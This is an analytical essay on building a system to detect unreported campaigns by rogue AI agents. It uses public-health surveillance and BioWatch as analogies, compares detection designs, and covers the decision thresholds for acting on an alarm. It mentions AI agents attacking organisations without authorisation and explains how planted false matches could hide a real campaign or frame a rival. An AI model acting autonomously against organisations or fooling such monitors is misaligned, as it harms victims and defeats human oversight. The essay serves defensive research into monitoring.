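In November 2001, New York City's health department began collecting hospital emergency department records daily, partly to get early warning of a biological attack. A program sorted patients by complaint and checked for unusual numbers across the city or around a single hospital or postal district. Balter, Weiss and colleagues reviewed the results for vomiting and diarrhoea up to August 2004 in *Three Years of Emergency Department Gastrointestinal Syndromic Surveillance in New York City*.

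| | Number | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Citywide signals | 98 | 73 fell during seasonal waves of stomach viruses, and investigators linked one other rise to a real increase after a power cut |
| Local signals | 138 | Investigators linked none to an outbreak |
| Outbreaks reported in other ways | 49 | The system detected none |

About three quarters of the citywide signals coincided with real waves of illness, but the city has these every year. Local outbreaks are closer to an unreported campaign. None of the 138 local signals matched a confirmed outbreak, and the system detected none of the 49 known local outbreaks. The rule of three puts the upper limits at about 2% for precision and 6% for the detection rate. The limit on precision is uncertain because staff documented only 20 of their 236 investigations in writing and the hospital records contained little detail, so some local signals may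 have been real outbreaks that nobody could confirm.

The main reason for the missed outbreaks was that few or none of the patients went to an emergency department, which happened in 36 of the 49. In another 11, patients did go, but some went to hospitals outside the system, some arrived over several days or weeks, and staff recorded some groups under labels such as "school incident" that the program did not recognise.

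One of the missed outbreaks made 150 schoolchildren ill. Sixty-five of them went to a hospital that was not yet sending data, and a doctor there phoned the health department the same day. Balter and colleagues later ran the hospital's records through the program. It found six cases of diarrhoea in the school's district, against an expected 0.2, but that excess would have ranked only 25th among the 138 local signals, and staff would probably have ignored it. Separate analyses by age group and symptom gave a much clearer signal. Running those analyses every day would have added 296 signals a year to the existing 86 or so.

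A Minnesota study had similar results. In *Ambulatory-Care Diagnoses as Potential Indicators of Outbreaks of Gastrointestinal Illness*, Yih, Abrams and colleagues analysed two years of doctors' diagnoses, using a threshold expected to produce one false signal every two weeks, or 52 in all. They got 58 signals and could not match any of them with certainty to the 110 outbreaks the health department knew of in that period. The records covered only about 8% of the local population, which made outbreaks harder to detect than they would be for a system with full coverage.

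Larger outbreaks are easier to find. Issues in Science and Technology describes a test in which four research teams looked for past outbreaks in data from five metropolitan areas. At a rate of one false alarm every two to six weeks, each team's best method found all eight respiratory outbreaks, and the teams typically found six of the seven stomach outbreaks. However, doctors would notice a very large outbreak anyway, and according to the article, the range of outbreak sizes between barely detectable and obvious may be small.

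These results suggest the 50% detection rate is the most optimistic number in the invented example. If agents mostly worked where the system had no sensors, or did things its sensors did not record, *d* might be 10%. The chance of three matching alarms would then fall from 94.5% to 7%, and with one shared harmless cause a week, precision would fall from 18% to 1.6%.

BioWatch shows that a low false positive rate does not solve the problem either. GAO counted 149 alarms from 2003 to 2014, none of them related to an attack or a threat to public health. If all of the roughly 600 samplers had run daily for those twelve years, that would be one false alarm per 18,000 or so samples, far lower than the 1 in 1,000 assumed in the example. Harmless relatives of the bacterium that causes rabbit fever triggered most of the alarms, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. system to detect bioterrorism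 can’t be counted on, government watchdog finds* (2015).

### Five designs compared

An observer can start from something other than traffic anomalies. The table compares five designs for finding unreported campaigns. "Measured" marks entries based on observed cases, "calculated" marks results from the invented example, and "judgement" marks estimates based on neither. The calculated entries are also partly judgement, since someone had to choose the inputs.

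| Design | Precision | Coverage | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw traffic anomalies | Below 2% (calculated) | Almost every campaign that touches ten monitored networks, if *d* is 50% (calculated) | About a day (judgement) |
| Correlated anomalies | 2% to 70% with shared harmless causes (calculated) | 95% if agents repeat themselves, close to zero if they don't (calculated) | Days (judgement) |
| Decoys | High for unauthorised contact, uncertain for AI agents (judgement, from Palisade's small counts) | Probably below 1% on the open Internet (judgement) | Minutes (judgement) |
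| Search from a known case | High for the best-supported finds, unknown for the rest (partly measured) | Only agents that resemble known ones (judgement) | 103 days at the German wiki, 201 for the first well-supported urlquery.net case (measured) |
| Tips followed by investigation | Low at first, high after investigation (judgement) | Unknown, and zero where nobody notices or nobody talks (judgement) | Same day for the New York school, months in other cases (measured) |

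No design does well in all three columns. A similar trade-off appears in seismic monitoring, where researchers can measure both precision and coverage. *Signal-based Bayesian Seismic Monitoring* (2017) tested several methods on the western United States. Analyst-reviewed events were almost all real but made up only 9% of the events in a more detailed regional record. The most sensitive automatic method found 33% of the events in that record, at a precision of 14%.

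Reports from people have the best record in the health data. The department learned of all 49 New York outbreaks through reports, and the statistical system found none of them. The comparison is biased towards reports, because the list of 49 could not include an outbreak that nobody reported. Still, a doctor who calls to report 65 vomiting children from one school supplies context that an anomaly detector lacks.

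New sources of tips about agents are appearing. Axios' *Tech companies propose tracking rogue AI agents* (2026) reports that a coalition of more than 120 organisations, including Nvidia and CrowdStrike, has proposed that participating companies disclose certain agent incidents and keep detailed records of them. The proposal would help most with companies that want to be open. Euronews' *Got a rogue AI?* (2026) describes two hotlines through which AI agents can report suspected misbehaviour by other agents. Agents may see things that no person does, but they could send far more false reports. If a million agents each made one mistaken report a year, a hotline would receive about 2,700 false reports a day.

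Public posts are another source, but they need a lot of sorting. Shaffer Shane and colleagues found about one incident for every 263 transcripts, even though they collected only posts that matched their search terms. They argue that posts can give warning within minutes, whereas the EU's AI Act allows companies between two and 15 days to report a serious incident.

Some published precision figures are much higher than those in the table. *GenAI-Driven Threat Detection with Microsoft Security Copilot* (2026) reports that customers judged 80.1% of 1,088 alerts correct, across 208 organisations. Precision was lowest, at 72.9%, for the first stage of a break-in, when there is little context. These results come from working networks, but the detector searched incidents that were already under investigation, where the base rate is far higher than on an ordinary day. It could also read records from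 inside each organisation, which an outside observer usually can't.

*A Case-Control Measurement Study of OSINT Source Effectiveness for Critical Infrastructure Defense* (2026) measured whether public sources gave warning of attacks on infrastructure. Alerts from the US government's cybersecurity agency preceded 28% of the attacks, with a median lead of 32 days. A group of leading security vendors covered 78% of the attacks at a precision of 91%. The published figures imply that the test contained 54 attacks and 12 comparison cases without an attack, and that the vendors raised warnings in four of the 12. A vendor warning therefore multiplied the odds of an attack by only about 2.3. If one threat in 100 led to an attack, the vendors' precision would be 2.3% instead of 91%.

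### How sure each response requires someone to be

Whether 18% is good enough depends on how the observer responds to an alarm. Acting on an alarm is worthwhile when *p* > *C*/(*B* + *C*), where *C* is the loss from acting on a false alarm and *B* is the loss averted by acting on a real one. The table sets *B* to 1 for each response and uses invented values of *C*.

| Response | *C* | Act if *p* exceeds | Raw alarm at 0.17% | Matched alarms at 18% |
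|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheap private check | 0.001 | 0.1% | Yes, if staff have time | Yes |
| Confidential query to an operator or government | 0.05 | 4.8% | No | Yes |
| Public accusation | 10 | 91% | No | No |

A private check harms nobody if the alarm is false, so very low precision is enough as long as there are enough staff to do the checks. If each check takes an hour, the 3,005 single alarms in the example would occupy about 20 full-time staff, who would find one campaign a month. The same staff could check the matched alarms in an afternoon.

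A confidential query takes more effort, because the recipient has to search its records and may stop answering if most queries turn up nothing. But it can add far stronger evidence than any outside sensor. OpenAI and Hugging Face established within days that they were dealing with the same agents, once they compared credentials and server names. A query can also alert an operator with something to hide, so an observer should save copies of public records before asking, and may prefer to ask a government or the owner of an affected system first.

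A public accusation needs a higher *p* than the other two responses because a false one can damage a company or a relationship between governments, and that harm remains after a correction. Its benefit, *B*, also includes only what publicity achieves beyond a confidential query, which is little if the operator would have stopped the agents after a private message. If the operator ignores the message while the danger continues, *B* rises and the required *p* falls.

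The accuser also has to be right about several things at once. Suppose matched alarms indicate a real campaign with a probability of 95%. Given that, the chance is 90% that AI agents ran it and not people, then 90% that nobody with the right to do so had permitted it, and then 90% that the accuser has named the right operator. The accusation as a whole is correct with a probability of

0.95 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 ≈ 69%,

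which is well short of 91%. An observer could still publish the part that is well supported. Hugging Face did this in July 2026 when it announced that AI agents had attacked it without naming an operator.

Under the test-ban treaty, an alarm can lead to an on-site inspection before anyone makes an accusation. *Nuclear Security Applications of Antineutrino Detectors*, a 2009 review, notes that these inspections are meant to gather evidence on ambiguous events, and that seismologists have mistaken nuclear tests for earthquakes. An outside observer of AI agents has no right to inspect an operator's logs, so it has to rely on the confidential query, whose value depends on the operator answering honestly.

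False accusations also make it easier for guilty operators to deny true ones. Suppose an observer publishes every matched alarm, 18% of them are right, and every accused operator denies involvement. Then 82% of the denials are true, and a listener who knows the observer's record has good reason to believe the next denial, even if it is false. BioWatch had a similar problem out of public view. The Los Angeles Times reported that health authorities decided to disregard its alerts, sometimes after hours of tense discussion. Homeland Security officials insisted that the alerts were not "false positives", because the samplers had detected something real in the air. That may have been true of the equipment, but it didn't help anyone decide whether a city was under attack.

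### False signals on purpose

Anyone who knows the matching rule can trigger it with little effort by leaving the same fingerprint on three networks. One planted match a week would cut precision in the example from 95% to 18%, just as one faulty update a week would.

The attacker might want to hide its own campaign. If investigators can examine ten matches a month, chosen at random, and the attacker plants 90 false ones, the real match has about an 11% chance of being examined. The attacker might also want to discredit the system before it finds anything, or to direct suspicion at a rival. Framing a rival is the most dangerous of these for an observer who plans to make accusations. If a forger can copy every clue that points to a company, those clues are as likely to appear when the company has been framed as when it is guilty, and collecting more of them does not help investigators tell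 which is true.

Evidence should therefore count for more the harder it would have been to fake. Shaffer Shane and colleagues used screenshots and public links to conversations, and they point out that nobody can doctor the links. But a genuine transcript can still record a staged conversation. A website's own log from before the first public report is stronger evidence, and private details that two organisations hold separately, such as a stolen credential, are stronger still.

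These checks are slow, and most need the cooperation of a website or company. They are practical for a few cases a month but not for 3,000, so the system has to reduce the number of alarms before anyone can test them for forgery.

### Whether to build one

One reason to build such a system is that so little is known about the threat. Mittelsteadt and colleagues write that policymakers have almost no empirical basis for judging how autonomous agents are changing it, and that nobody can disrupt an attacker's infrastructure without first identifying it. Verma (2026), in *Containing AI Agents Is Not the Same as Controlling Them*, argues that although companies moved quickly to contain their agents after the incidents of the summer, the ability to detect a loss of control still lags behind what AI systems can do. Even a system with 18% precision would give investigators a list of about five cases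 a month, one of them real. They currently have no such list.

In Lohn's layered-defence example, raising the detection rate by a few percentage points greatly reduces the chance that any attacker succeeds. This is another reason to value small gains, but it applies more to defenders who can remove an intruder at once than to an outside observer who learns of a campaign days later.

The system's records would be a more certain benefit. The searches of 2026 depended on records that the German wiki and urlquery.net happened to have kept. Even if a system that stored fingerprints from 100,000 networks missed a campaign when it happened, investigators might still be able to use those fingerprints to find the campaign's full extent within hours of the first tip.

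The strongest objection is that people would trust the system when it raised no alarm. New York's officials used their system for reassurance during the anthrax attacks of 2001 and the Republican convention of 2004. That was reasonable for a citywide wave of illness, which the system could detect, but the lack of an alarm was almost no evidence against a local outbreak. In the invented example, a month without a match reduces the odds of a campaign about twentyfold if *d* is 50%, but only by 7% if *d* is 10%. Nobody could say which value of *d* was right, and a government or company that wanted to avoid stricter rules would have an incentive to quote the first figure.

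A warning system can also be expensive without providing much useful information. BioWatch cost nearly $87 million in 2015, or about $7 million per alarm at its average alarm rate. After 12 years, GAO found that the department running it still lacked reliable information about what it could detect. New York's system cost about $150,000 a year, according to the city's estimate in Issues in Science and Technology, and staff used it to supplement doctors' reports.

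The New York model is the better one to copy. A cheap system that stores records, sends matched alarms to a small team and helps investigate tips would be useful even at a precision of 18%, because a false alarm would take a few hours of private work. The same system would do harm if it published its alarms automatically, or if anyone treated a month without alarms as evidence that there was no campaign.
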